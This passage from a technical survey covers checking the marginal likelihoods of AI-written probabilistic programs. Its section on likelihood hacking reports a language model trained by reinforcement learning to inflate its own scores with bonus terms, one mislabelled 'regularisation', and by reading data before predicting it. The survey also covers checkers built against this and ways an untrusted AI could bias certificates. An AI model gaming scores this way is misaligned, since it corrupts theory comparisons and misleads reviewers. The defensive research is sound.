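with no rounding anywhere. Repeating the calculation for all eight possible sequences would also confirm that the theory is normalised. However, a program with 100 two-way choices can have 2¹⁰⁰ paths, far too many to follow one by one, so larger programs would need certificates that let the kernel skip most of the work.

A checker for programs with continuous quantities could use the kernel of an existing proof assistant. People would add a syntax for programs, a list of standard distributions, the s-finite meaning of each command, and a definition of the score as total mass. An AI would submit a program and a proof that its total mass is, say, 1/4. The language should have `observe` but no free-standing `score` command, and should require every measurement to state its precision. The rules for swapping lines or changing variables can be proved as theorems,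 like the shortcut rules of Wu and colleagues, so they would not enlarge the trusted base.

People would have to read the added definitions carefully, and ProbCompCert's 1,060-line semantics gives a rough idea of their length. None of the projects above combines all the parts. Rocq has a formal syntax with an s-finite semantics, while Lean has Mathlib and several independent checkers.

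## Can an AI inflate the likelihood that its own program reports?

An AI can easily inflate the likelihood that its program reports, because a program that is not normalised can report any score. Rewarding an AI for high marginal likelihoods therefore also rewards it for breaking normalisation. Jacek Karwowski, Younesse Kaddar and colleagues call this *likelihood hacking*. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, they trained language models until some of the models' programs did this, then designed a small language in which likelihood hacking is impossible.

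### Three ways to get a perfect score

A program is likelihood hacking if the scores it would report for all possible data do not add up to 1. If Z(*y*) is the score for data *y*, this total is M = Σ Z(*y*), or an integral for continuous data.

Suppose an AI submits Theory A, the fair coin, with one extra line:

```
score(8)
observe(Bernoulli(1/2), heads)
observe(Bernoulli(1/2), heads)
observe(Bernoulli(1/2), heads)
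```

Each of the eight possible sequences now scores 8 × 1/8 = 1, so M is 8. (Most languages store the logarithm of the weight, so the extra line would add log 8, about 2.08.) Without the extra line, Theory A scores 1/8 on three heads and Theory B scores 1/4. With it, Theory A scores 1, and with equal priors its posterior rises from 1/3 to 4/5. Theory A would also outscore Theory B on the other seven sequences, although it still describes a fair coin.

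The AI could also inflate the likelihood without the `score` command, by writing a program that reads each toss before predicting it and sets the chance of heads to 1 if the toss was heads and 0 if it was tails. Some languages also let programmers add distributions together, and `Bernoulli(1/2) + Bernoulli(1/2)` gives heads and tails a "probability" of 1 each. A program that uses either method reports 1 for each of the eight sequences, so M is 8 again.

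The definition ignores intent. It also covers programs whose total is below one, though these usually only handicap themselves.

### What the trained model wrote

The main experiment also used three yes-or-no outcomes as data. Karwowski and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, write programs in PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian statistics. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write programs like those that received high rewards. Each program's reward was the logarithm of the marginal likelihood that the program reported. Each training step called for 800 programs, and the two runs lasted 29 and 28 steps.

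A normalised program cannot give any of the eight data sets a probability above 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a normalised program cannot earn a positive reward. To catch programs that inflated their scores without earning a positive reward, the researchers also estimated M, the sum of a program's scores for all eight data sets. They did this every five steps for between five and ten programs, and flagged a program if log M was more than 0.05 away from zero. The margin allows for sampling error in the estimates, but it also means that a program that inflated its scores by 5% could pass.

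By step 5, each run had produced one hacked program among the eight checked. Some programs earned rewards between +7 and the researchers' cap of +20. A reward of 7 corresponds to a "probability" of about 1,100. Every program with a reward above 3 contained a bonus term, which PyMC calls a `Potential`.

The simplest of these bonuses was a constant 9.21, which multiplied the score of every data set by about 10,000. Another, called "regularisation", grew as *p* approached 1/2. Real regularisation discourages extreme parameter values, and programmers use `Potential` for it, so the model may have copied a familiar label. The label would still mislead a reviewer skimming the code.

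One program added log 4, which quadrupled all its scores, but its reward was still only −0.51. An honest program could get that reward, so rejecting every positive reward would not have caught the inflation.

Hacks were rare throughout both runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| With a `Potential` term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| With a positive reward | 64 (0.4%) | 42 (0.2%) |
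| At the +20 limit | 5 | 12 |

For comparison, the researchers collected 1,400 programs from seven language models without this training, and an automatic classifier flagged fewer than 1% of them. The comparison is rough because Qwen3-4B was not one of the seven and a `Potential` term is not always a hack. In a wider audit of six training runs without safeguards, 11 of 961 sampled programs failed the normalisation check. The trick appeared quickly in training but did not become dominant within these short runs.

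A longer experiment did not settle whether it eventually would. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps to fit straight lines in Stan. One of its programs added the squares of its prediction errors to its score, so worse predictions raised the score. That program received a reward of 1,842, compared with an average of about −3. But the model soon converged on a small set of ordinary programs, and the share of hacks showed no clear rise. One of the published prompts contained an example that scores the data twice, introduced as "a compact high-score pattern", so the model did not have to discover that exploit by itself.

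### Three rules that force the total to one

The safe language that Karwowski and colleagues designed adds three restrictions to an ordinary probabilistic language:

1. A program must use each data point exactly once, as the value in an `observe` command, and may observe nothing else. After that it may reuse the value freely.
2. There is no `score` command.
3. Every `observe` must use a proper distribution, so programs cannot add distributions together. They can still mix them with weights that sum to one.

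Banning `score` would achieve little without the restriction on what a program may observe. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) gives a simple way around such a ban. An exponential distribution with rate *z* has density *z* at zero, so `observe(Exponential(8), 0)` multiplies the weight by 8, just as `score(8)` does. The safe language rejects this line because the 0 is not a data point.

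The checker sketched at the end of the previous section would stop this trick in another way. It requires every measurement to have a stated precision, so no observation can raise a program's weight. But it would still need the single-use rule to stop a program from reading the tosses before predicting them.

Theory B shows why the rules work. For any fixed *p*, the probabilities of the third toss's two outcomes add up to 1, so summing over that toss leaves the scores for the first two. Summing over the second toss and then the first in the same way leaves a total of 1.

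The general proof does the same for every construct in the language. When one piece of a program follows another, the later piece has a total of one whatever value the earlier piece passed to it, so we can sum over its data first. This requires swapping a sum over data with an average over latent variables, which the theory of s-finite kernels permits. A program can reuse a toss after observing it without changing the total. The chance of heads on the second toss may depend on the first toss, but the chances of heads and tails still add up to one.

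If a program branches, both branches must use the same data. This rules out the height program from Jacobs, in which half of the runs ignored the measurement. A program may still toss a virtual coin to choose between two distributions for the same measurement, because each branch then observes it once.

The theorem covers an idealised language with exact real numbers, no recursion and no functions as values. A safe program can still report an infinite score for particular data, as the astronomer's program did. Within those limits, the only way to raise a program's average score on new data is to predict that data better.

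### Checking PyMC and Stan programs

Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers that apply these ideas to languages people use. SafePyMC inspects a finished PyMC model before anyone runs it. It rejects models that contain `Potential` terms or unrestricted custom densities, and models that do not observe the data provided.

In the main test, SafePyMC rejected all 20 hacked programs and accepted the one honest program. The 20 were chosen from the programs with the highest rewards, nearly all of which relied on `Potential`, so banning that command was enough to reject them. Accepting one honest program is also very little evidence that a checker accepts honest work in general. In a larger audit, SafePyMC rejected all 116 programs with positive rewards, but hacks with ordinary rewards are harder to find.

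The training runs also produced a program that calculated its chance of heads from the outcome it was about to predict. The normalisation check flagged it, but SafePyMC's three conditions don't forbid it. The researchers also acknowledge that SafePyMC can never be complete, because Python lets a program alter its own objects while it runs.

Stan is more restrictive, so its programs are easier to check. SafeStan reads the source code and rejects every command that changes the score directly, including `target +=`, Stan's equivalent of `score`. The user names the data to protect. Each protected variable must appear exactly once as an observation, with one of Stan's built-in distributions, and the program cannot use it before that point. Each unknown parameter must have exactly one prior.

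The researchers tried a lightweight version of SafeStan during 12 steps of training, after automatically translating each PyMC program into Stan. The safeguard penalised eight of the 4,800 programs. A crude preliminary filter rejected five of them only because they mentioned `Potential` in a comment, and SafeStan itself caught the other three.

Later normalisation checks on 218 programs from runs with this safeguard found no hacks. At the rate in the unguarded runs, 218 programs would contain only two or three hacks, so finding none is weak evidence that the safeguard prevents them. According to the paper's abstract, SafeStan "suppresses" likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure. The narrower claim in the body, that the safeguards worked inside the training loop and rejected programs, is closer to what the data support.

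They also tried a language model, GPT-5.2, as the judge. It examined 9,203 programs and flagged five as hacked. A later check of 420 programs from runs with the judge found no hacks, which is somewhat stronger evidence. But no theorem guarantees the verdicts of such a judge, and anyone relying on it has to trust another neural network.

### How many published models would pass?

Safety rules are no use if they exclude most real models, so Karwowski and colleagues tested SafeStan's rules on 1,163 Stan models from textbooks, tutorials, conference talks and other public collections. They had a language model try to rewrite each one for SafeStan without changing its meaning. Of these, 315 needed no changes and 406 needed only mechanical ones, such as reordering lines, for a total of 721, or 62%. They then ran the originals and the rewritten versions to check that the results matched.

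The share varied a lot between collections. In one statistician's case studies it was 88%, but in posteriordb, a collection for testing statistical software, it was 49%. The remaining 442 models needed larger changes, for these reasons:

| Obstacle | Models |
|---|---|
| Flat or otherwise improper priors | 164 |
| Mixtures written out by hand | 40 |
| Other hand-written likelihoods | 109 |
| Hand-written priors or processes | 43 |
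| Data needing a different interface | 50 |
| Everything else | 36 |

A flat prior on an unbounded parameter gives every value equal weight. The posterior can still be valid, but the prior's total mass is infinite, so the model has no meaningful marginal likelihood. SafeStan is right to reject such a model if it will be used to compare theories.

The researchers suggest replacing flat priors with very wide proper ones and adding a command for mixtures. They project that these two changes would bring in another 204 models, for a total of 925, or 79.5%.

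Adding a mixture command is straightforward, but replacing a flat prior changes the theory's score. Suppose the data show that a parameter lies close to 3. A uniform prior from −1,000 to 1,000 gives almost the same posterior as one from −100 to 100, but only a tenth of the marginal likelihood, because it spreads its probability over ten times the range. Someone has to choose and justify the width, and a checker can only confirm that the prior is proper.

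Many hand-written likelihoods are correct. Stan cannot sample latent variables that take only whole-number values, so programmers average over them by hand and add the result with `target +=`, for example in studies that estimate animal populations by catching and recatching individuals. SafeStan cannot tell a correct average from a bonus, so it rejects both. A proof assistant could accept the correct ones if their authors supplied a proof of normalisation, but each model would take much more work.

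These percentages describe models that somebody had already written in Stan. Many scientific theories exist only as simulators, with no likelihood to translate.

### What a normalised program can still get wrong

SafeStan examines a program's text, but a program that passes this check can still fail during calculation. Karwowski and colleagues give the example of overflow, where a number becomes too large for the computer to store. *AI4BayesCode* (2026), a system that turns plain-language descriptions into statistical software, tests for such failures. It runs more than twenty checks for common programming mistakes, then tries the software on simulated data and looks for instability and unreliable posteriors. These tests find many faults but don't prove that the software will work correctly on a new data set.

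Most marginal likelihoods are also too hard to calculate exactly, so software estimates them, and the error can depend on how someone wrote the program. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) demonstrates this with a method by Justin Domke. A language model writes many candidate programs for a problem, and the method weights each program's predictions by its estimated marginal likelihood. The estimate is a lower bound, so it should not exceed the true value.

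Xu's main example is a standard model of the effects of test coaching at eight schools. One program draws each school's effect from a bell curve with average μ and spread τ. Another draws a number for each school from a bell curve with average 0 and spread 1, multiplies it by τ and adds μ. The two programs define the same model, so their true marginal likelihoods are identical. But with a common, simple type of bound, the second program gets 6.1 times the weight of the first. Much more computation reduces the ratio only to 2.2.

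With the better approximation that Domke's method uses, Xu still found ratios of 1.9 for eight schools and 8.9 for an artificial problem with 64 groups. In other models the first style of program did better, so always choosing the same style would not solve the problem. Language models also differ in which style they use, with the share of programs in the first style ranging from 0% to 100% across six of them.

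Both programs are normalised, so a normalisation check would accept them. A valid lower bound cannot inflate a theory's score but can understate it, so an untrusted author could favour one theory by writing it in the form with the tight bound and its rival in the form with the loose one. Xu addresses this by generating other versions of each program from templates, verifying that they define the same model, and keeping the highest bound.

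*Stochastic Summaries* (2026) describes a system that searches for programs with high marginal likelihoods, and it acknowledges a similar bias. The system can calculate some scores exactly but uses a lower bound for others, so its search favours programs with simpler likelihoods. An approximation can therefore bias a comparison even when nobody is trying to inflate a score.

Finally, a program can be normalised and correctly scored but still describe the world badly. The bus program in the previous section assumed that buses arrive independently. If buses tend to arrive in bunches, the counts vary more than the program allows, but SafeStan would still accept the program.

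Such mistakes are common. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, asked language models to write probabilistic programs from neutral descriptions. Depending on the model, between 15% and 47% of the programs that ran were statistically wrong. This count includes programs with the wrong distribution and programs written in a form that makes the sampler fail. Ordinary software tests, which confirmed that a program ran and returned numbers of the right shape, caught none of them.

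Statistical checks did much better. One generates artificial data from the fitted program and compares them with the real data. A set of such checks caught 62% of 200 cases with planted errors and raised false alarms on 2% of correct programs. Adding an automatic search through standard models raised the detection rate to 78%. Unlike a sound checker, these methods can accept a wrong program, but they test something that a normalisation check does not.

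A wrong but normalised theory does less damage to a comparison than a hacked one, because a theory that predicts the data better can still beat it. The greater risk is that people or AIs treat passing the check as a sign that the theory is right. In the same study, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned only that the program might be wrong, it repaired 75% of the errors that were invisible in the code. It repaired 25% when it learned that the program had passed all its tests.

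## Can a marginal likelihood be checked more cheaply than it is computed?

A normalised program can still come with a wrong score, because its author may have miscalculated or lied. The factors of RSA-896 took ten days to compute, but anyone can check them in a moment by multiplying them. The score of Theory B, in which a coin has an unknown chance *p* of landing heads, is just as easy to check, because *p*⁴/4 certifies it for three heads. Few real theories have a formula like that. Researchers have developed certificates for theories whose unknowns are all discrete, but producing and checking one usually takes longer than calculating the score. For continuous unknowns they have guaranteed bounds, but these become impractical as the number of latent variables grows.

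### Why scores are hard to calculate

This program tosses two fair coins and records whether at least one of them landed heads:

```
a = sample(Bernoulli(1/2))
b = sample(Bernoulli(1/2))
observe(Bernoulli(1 if (a or b) else 0), yes)
```

Three of the four ways the coins can land give "yes", so the marginal likelihood is 3/4. If we replace "a or b" with a logical formula in *n* variables, the program tosses *n* coins, and its marginal likelihood is the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2ⁿ. Anyone who could quickly calculate the marginal likelihood of every such program could therefore quickly count the solutions of every formula.

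Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, a common way of writing discrete theories as diagrams of causes and effects. A fast method for exact inference would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Dan Roth later showed that exact inference is as hard as counting solutions, which most researchers believe is much harder than finding one.

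Approximating the score is no easier in the worst case. The program's score is zero if the formula has no solution and at least 1/2ⁿ if it has one, so even an estimate accurate only to within a factor of a thousand is enough to determine whether a solution exists.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a posterior to within a fixed error is also NP-hard. To see why, suppose a rival theory has the same prior as our program and gives "yes" a probability of 1/4ⁿ. If the formula has a solution, our program gives "yes" at least 2ⁿ times the probability that the rival does, so its posterior is close to 1. If the formula has no solution, its posterior is 0. An estimate of the posterior with an error of up to 0.4 would therefore be enough to determine whether the formula has a solution.

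These results concern only the hardest theories of each size. A program that tosses a thousand coins is still easy to score if the coins don't affect each other.

### What the October 2026 refutation changes

NP-hardness doesn't establish how long a calculation must take. To bound the time, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving formulas with *n* variables and three alternatives per clause takes at least 2^(ε*n*) steps for some fixed ε > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October 2026.

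The refutation extends to counting. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain that both algorithms count the solutions, in time

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

for any fixed number of alternatives per clause. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, so the counting version of the hypothesis is false too. It follows that nobody can still argue that scoring the coin program must take 2^(ε*n*) steps when its formula has short clauses.

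The theorems of Cooper, Roth, and Dagum and Luby still stand because they never depended on the hypothesis. They would lose their force only if someone proved that P = NP, which remains an open question. The new algorithms are also too slow to contradict an older conjecture, proposed by Stearns and Hunt in 1990, that no algorithm solves every formula of length *L* in 2^(*L*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds based on the refuted hypothesis also follow from this conjecture, with a very slightly smaller exponent. The counting version of the conjecture even covers formulas whose clauses have only two alternatives, for which finding a solution is easy.

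The new algorithms make no difference in practice. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) works out the constants in OpenAI's proof. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no improvement over trying every combination until the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) considers formulas with one clause per variable. For these, the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier methods only from about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lower that to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

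How someone translates a theory into a formula can also cancel the theoretical gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the natural formula for saying part of a network is connected uses about *n* log *n* variables, too many for the new bounds to remain subexponential in *n*.

### Certificates for exact counts

None of this rules out certificates, because a problem can be hard to solve and still have solutions that are easy to check. For example, a list of three solutions proves that "a or b" has at least three, and a SAT certificate can prove that it has no others. But this method is infeasible for a formula with 10²⁰ solutions, because there are too many to list.

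*Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) certifies such counts by rewriting the formula as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. An untrusted program called D4 produces the circuit, which obeys two rules. The inputs to an "and" gate must not share any variables, so the gate's probability is the product of theirs. The inputs to an "or" gate must never both be true, so their probabilities can be added.

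The formula "a or b" breaks the rule for "or", because a and b can both be true. Adding their probabilities would give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The equivalent circuit "a, or else not a and b" obeys both rules and gives

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

If coin a lands heads with probability 0.2 and coin b with probability 0.3, the same circuit gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. One pass through the circuit computes this probability, even when the circuit has billions of solutions. For a discrete theory written in this form, the result is the marginal likelihood.

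The certificate has to prove that the circuit and the formula have exactly the same solutions, because missing solutions would make the score too low and extra ones would make it too high. Most of the proof consists of added clauses with citations, as in a SAT proof, but the rule for adding clauses is stricter. A SAT proof may add the clause "a" to the formula "a or b", but a counting proof may not, because this would reduce the number of solutions from three to two.

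Bryant and colleagues found that a rival system, CD4, allowed such steps. They confirmed that a faulty or malicious version of CD4's compiler could get an incorrect circuit past the checker. They wrote their own checker in Lean and proved it sound, and they report that working on the proof exposed subtle conditions they would otherwise have missed.

They tested their tools on 180 problems from a 2022 model-counting competition. D4 finished 123 of them within 4,000 seconds, and the tools fully certified 111 of those. Producing the certificate, checking it and counting took a median of 12.5 times as long as D4, and 177 times as long in the worst case. Some proof files were larger than 150 gigabytes. These times are for a fast checker written in C. The verified checker was typically about 3.5 times slower on all but the smallest problems.

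Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, turned certificates of this kind into Lean theorems. They used the same 180 problems, ignoring any weights, and obtained theorems for 96. On these, D4 took a median of 3.5 seconds to count, producing the certificate took about 30 seconds, and Lean took about 16 seconds to check it, much of that to start up. Checking therefore took longer than counting, even excluding the time to produce the certificate.

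Their largest theorem states that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are eight-by-eight grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. It combines 737 certificates, which total 7.9 terabytes and took Lean 90 hours to process. The trusted base includes Lean's compiler and runtime because these certificates are too large for the kernel.

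Fichte and Szeider also found mistakes in the existing checkers. The unverified C checker reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates because of a bug in its handling of fractions. Bryant and colleagues had run D4 thousands of times without seeing a wrong result, so in these tests the C checker was less reliable than the program it was checking. The verified checker gave the right count every time, but its proof relied on two unproved lemmas. Fichte and Szeider proved both directly and did not have to change the checker.

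Neither project starts from a probabilistic program. Someone would have to translate such a program into a weighted formula and prove the translation correct, much as Fichte and Szeider's users must prove that their formulas describe Latin squares.

### Certificates for approximate counts

An approximate count is often accurate enough to compare theories, since one theory may fit the data thousands of times better than another. The program ApproxMC estimates how many solutions a formula has by adding random conditions, such as "an odd number of a, c and f are true". Each condition removes about half the remaining solutions. If a formula has a million solutions, about 61 are left after 14 conditions. ApproxMC finds all of these and multiplies their number by 2¹⁴, which gives about a million. It repeats this several times with new conditions and reports the median.

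McConnell and colleagues argued that randomised algorithms are hard to certify in this way, because a random estimate can be wrong even when the program has made no mistake. To address this, Tan, Yang and colleagues proved once, in Isabelle, that their method gives a good estimate with high probability (*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, 2024). A certificate then shows that a particular run followed the method.

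With the standard settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, and the certificate covers nine rounds. For each round, it gives the number of conditions, at least 73 solutions that remain when the last condition is dropped, and all the solutions that remain when every condition applies. A SAT proof confirms that the second list is complete. In one example with 180 solutions, the certified estimate is 184.

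The user has to supply the random bits, because an untrusted AI that chose them could look for conditions that leave unusually many solutions, and every later step would still pass the check.

A version of ApproxMC that writes certificates solved 1,202 of 1,896 test problems, and the checker certified 1,018 of those within the same time and memory limits. On average, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting. Writing the certificates added little time. The work on them also exposed a bug in the underlying SAT solver, a slight bias in the random sampling, and minor flaws in the published analysis of the method.

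If each of two theories' scores is within a factor of 1.8 of its true value, their ratio is within a factor of about 3.2. This is accurate enough to confirm a thousandfold difference, but not to separate Theory A from Theory B. The tools count every solution equally, but an author can represent a probability such as 3/8 by adding three fair coins and accepting three of their eight outcomes.

### A check that is much cheaper than the calculation

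The *sum-check protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced around 1990, is the closest analogue to checking a factorization by multiplying the factors. In it, an untrusted prover exchanges messages with a checker that draws random numbers.

The protocol first turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. For "a or b" this is

*g*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*

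Summing *g* over the four combinations of 0 and 1 gives the number of solutions. OpenAI's counting algorithm starts from the same kind of sum, as Dias and Lima explain. But *g* also has values at other numbers, such as *g*(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23. These values aren't counts of anything, but they make it hard to cheat.

The prover starts by claiming a total. It then sends the sum of *g*(*a*, 0) and *g*(*a*, 1) as a polynomial in *a*, which here is the straight line *a* + 1. The table shows how the protocol continues for the true total of 3 and for a false claim of 4:

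| Step | Claim of 3 | Claim of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends a line in *a* | *a* + 1 | 2*a* + 1 |
| Checker adds its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3, correct | 1 + 3 = 4, correct |
| Checker draws *a* = 5 and works out the line there | 6 | 11 |
| Prover sends a line in *b*, with *a* = 5 | 5 − 4*b* | 5 + *b* |
| Checker adds its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 1 = 6, correct | 5 + 6 = 11, correct |
| Checker draws *b* = 7 and works out the line there | −23 | 12 |
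| Checker calculates *g*(5, 7) itself | −23, accept | −23, reject |

To support a false total, the prover has to send a false line. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line gives the true value for at most one choice of *a*. Unless the checker draws that number, the prover has to defend another false value in the next round. After the last round, the checker calculates *g* directly, which exposes a value that is still false. If the checker draws from 1,000 numbers, it accepts a false total with probability at most 2 in 1,000. Drawing from a larger range makes this probability as small as the user likes.

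A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but the checker handles only 300 short polynomials and evaluates the formula once. The method also works with unequal weights. For a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads, the prover and checker multiply *g* by 0.2*a* + 0.8(1 − *a*), and the total becomes a marginal likelihood.

The protocol reduces only the computation needed for checking. A prover that implements it directly still has to add up all 2³⁰⁰ combinations, which no computer can do. Soundness also becomes probabilistic, and it depends on the prover not knowing the random numbers in advance.

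### Guaranteed bounds for continuous unknowns

When a latent variable can take any value in a range, a checker can cut the range into intervals and bound the likelihood on each one. For Theory B and three heads, the score is the integral of *p*³ from 0 to 1. Between 0 and 1/2, *p*³ lies between 0 and 1/8. Between 1/2 and 1, it lies between 1/8 and 1. Each interval has a width of 1/2, so the score is at least

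1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16

and at most

1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1 = 9/16

More intervals bring the bounds closer to the true value of 1/4:

| Intervals | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/16 = 0.0625 | 9/16 = 0.5625 |
| 4 | 36/256 ≈ 0.141 | 100/256 ≈ 0.391 |
| 100 | 0.2450 | 0.2550 |
| 400 | 0.24875 | 0.25125 |

Four intervals are enough to show that Theory B scores higher than Theory A, the fair coin, which scores 0.125. With equal priors, the posterior probability of Theory B is between 0.53 and 0.76.

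With two latent variables the intervals become rectangles, and with more they become higher-dimensional boxes. Cutting each of ten variables into 400 intervals would give 400¹⁰ boxes, or about 10²⁶. Choosing the boxes well reduces the number, because a region where the likelihood hardly changes needs only one. An untrusted AI could search for good boxes, leaving the checker only to work through the list, but for many theories the list would still be far too long.

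Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, apply the idea to programs with branches, recursion and an unlimited number of random choices. They prove that the true value lies between their bounds and that, under mild conditions, finer boxes can bring the bounds arbitrarily close together.

Their lower and upper bounds have different requirements. For a lower bound, the boxes only have to avoid overlapping, because weights are never negative and leaving out a region cannot increase the sum. For an upper bound, the boxes must cover everything except a set of probability zero. Leaving out the interval from 1/2 to 1 in Theory B would give an "upper bound" of 1/16, a quarter of the true score. Counting has the same difference: listing some solutions is easy, but proving that there are no others requires an argument that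 covers every case.

To show that its theory beats a rival, an AI needs a lower bound on its own theory's marginal likelihood and an upper bound on the rival's. Certifying the rival's score therefore takes more computation.

Beutner and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called GuBPI. In one test, a pedestrian is lost on a long road, up to 3 kilometres from home, and repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 kilometre in a random direction until reaching home. A step counter then shows about 1.1 kilometres. The program has to infer where the walk began, and there is no limit on how many random moves the walk could take. GuBPI follows each path to a chosen depth and uses a cruder, automatically derived bound for the rest.

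GuBPI took 0.7 seconds to place one simple probability between 0.6134 and 0.6135. For another, it took 27 seconds and only narrowed the range to 0.87–0.97. A selection of recursive programs took between 21 and 192 seconds each. For three test questions, GuBPI's bounds contradicted those of an earlier tool, and a simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI's. GuBPI generally performs poorly when there are many latent variables, and the number of paths through a program can grow exponentially with its branches. It is also a complex tool that calculates its own bounds, rather than a small checker for bounds calculated elsewhere.

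Loops are a problem for discrete programs too. A program by Bagnall and colleagues, for example, requires a prime number of heads before the first tails. If the chance of heads is 2/3, the allowed cases with at most 12 heads add up to 0.3142, which is a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. The probability of 13 or more heads is (2/3)¹³, or about 0.0051, so the marginal likelihood can't be higher than 0.3193.

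In this program it is easy to see how quickly the remaining probability shrinks. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) describes a way to find such limits automatically. Running a loop a fixed number of times always gives a lower bound, but an upper bound needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. The paper uses invariants that guarantee the remaining probability eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. Not every program has a bound of this form. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) also uses proof certificates, in its case for the posterior probability of properties of a program's whole run, such as whether it stays in a safe state.

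### What random samples can show

Most statistical software estimates scores from random samples. For Theory B, it might draw many values of *p* and average *p*³. This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over all possible runs is the true score.

An unbiased estimate that is never negative gives a probable lower bound on the true score. The probability that it exceeds 100 times the true score is at most 1 in 100, because otherwise those runs alone would push the average above the true score. So the estimate divided by 100 is at or below the true score with a probability of at least 99%. That factor of 100 matters little when theories' scores differ by many powers of ten.

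The same argument does not give an upper bound. Suppose a latent variable is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the data have probability 1 if it falls in a range one millionth wide and one billionth otherwise. The true marginal likelihood is about one millionth. A thousand samples will all miss the narrow range 99.9% of the time. The estimate will then be one billionth, a thousand times too low, and no one could detect the error from the samples.

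An untrusted AI can still help by suggesting where to sample. With importance sampling, the checker draws from the suggested distribution and divides each sample's weight by the suggested density at that point. For Theory B, a perfect suggestion is the density 4*p*³, because every sample then gives *p*³ / (4*p*³) = 1/4. A bad suggestion makes the estimate less precise, and one that leaves out part of the range makes it too low on average, but the probable lower bound remains valid. The checker has to draw the samples itself, because an AI that ran the estimate 1,000 times and submitted the highest result could easily find one of the rare runs where a 99% guarantee fails.

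*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) also gives a probable upper bound. Its lower bound comes from methods such as annealed importance sampling, which moves samples gradually from the prior to the posterior. The upper bound comes from running the same process backwards, starting from an exact sample of the posterior.

Theory B shows why this works. Its posterior density is 4*p*³, so the average of 1/*p*³ over the posterior is 4, the inverse of the score. For a *p* drawn from the posterior, 1/*p*³ is therefore an unbiased estimate of that inverse, and a probable lower bound on the inverse gives a probable upper bound on the score. Moving in many small steps brings the two bounds closer together.

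Bidirectional Monte Carlo needs an exact sample from the posterior, which is hard to get in general but easy with simulated data. If we draw *p* from the prior and use it to simulate the coin tosses, that *p* is an exact sample from the posterior for those tosses. With real data, nobody knows *p*. Bidirectional Monte Carlo can therefore show how accurate an estimation method is on data simulated from the theory, and Grosse and colleagues used it to compare existing methods on three kinds of model. It cannot certify a theory's score on real measurements, which may look nothing like the simulated data if the theory is wrong.

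AIDE, which Marco Cusumano-Towner and Vikash Mansinghka published in 2017, works on real data, but it instead estimates how far the samples from one inference method differ in distribution from those of a trusted reference method. A small difference is reassuring only if the reference method is accurate, and AIDE does not check that.

### Bugs in inference software

In the example of the lost pedestrian, two standard methods gave clearly different answers. They were importance sampling in the language Anglican and a more sophisticated method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, in Pyro, a Python library for probabilistic programs. Beutner and colleagues used GuBPI's guaranteed bounds to show that Pyro's answer was wrong, while Anglican's was consistent with the bounds. Without such bounds, a user could not have known which answer to believe.

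That mistake came from using a method unsuited to the program, but the software also has ordinary bugs. In 2018 Saikat Dutta and colleagues presented ProbFuzz, a tool that generates test programs and data for them, then looks for crashes and inaccurate results. They found 67 previously unknown bugs in Edward, Pyro and Stan, three widely used systems. By the time of publication, the developers had accepted 51 of the team's fixes.

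Users also make mistakes that the software does not catch. Pyro often approximates a posterior with a second program, called a guide, which must produce only values that are possible under the model. Otherwise, the quantity that Pyro optimises may be undefined. Wonyeol Lee and colleagues wrote an automatic check for this in 2020 and tried it on eight examples from Pyro's website. Six passed, one used the inference engine in a non-standard way, and one had a bug.

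A checker that estimates scores by sampling would have to include its sampling software in the trusted base. Small samplers with their own correctness proofs, like those of Zar and SampCert, would be safer than a general inference engine.

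## What is lost when a simulator's likelihood must be written down?

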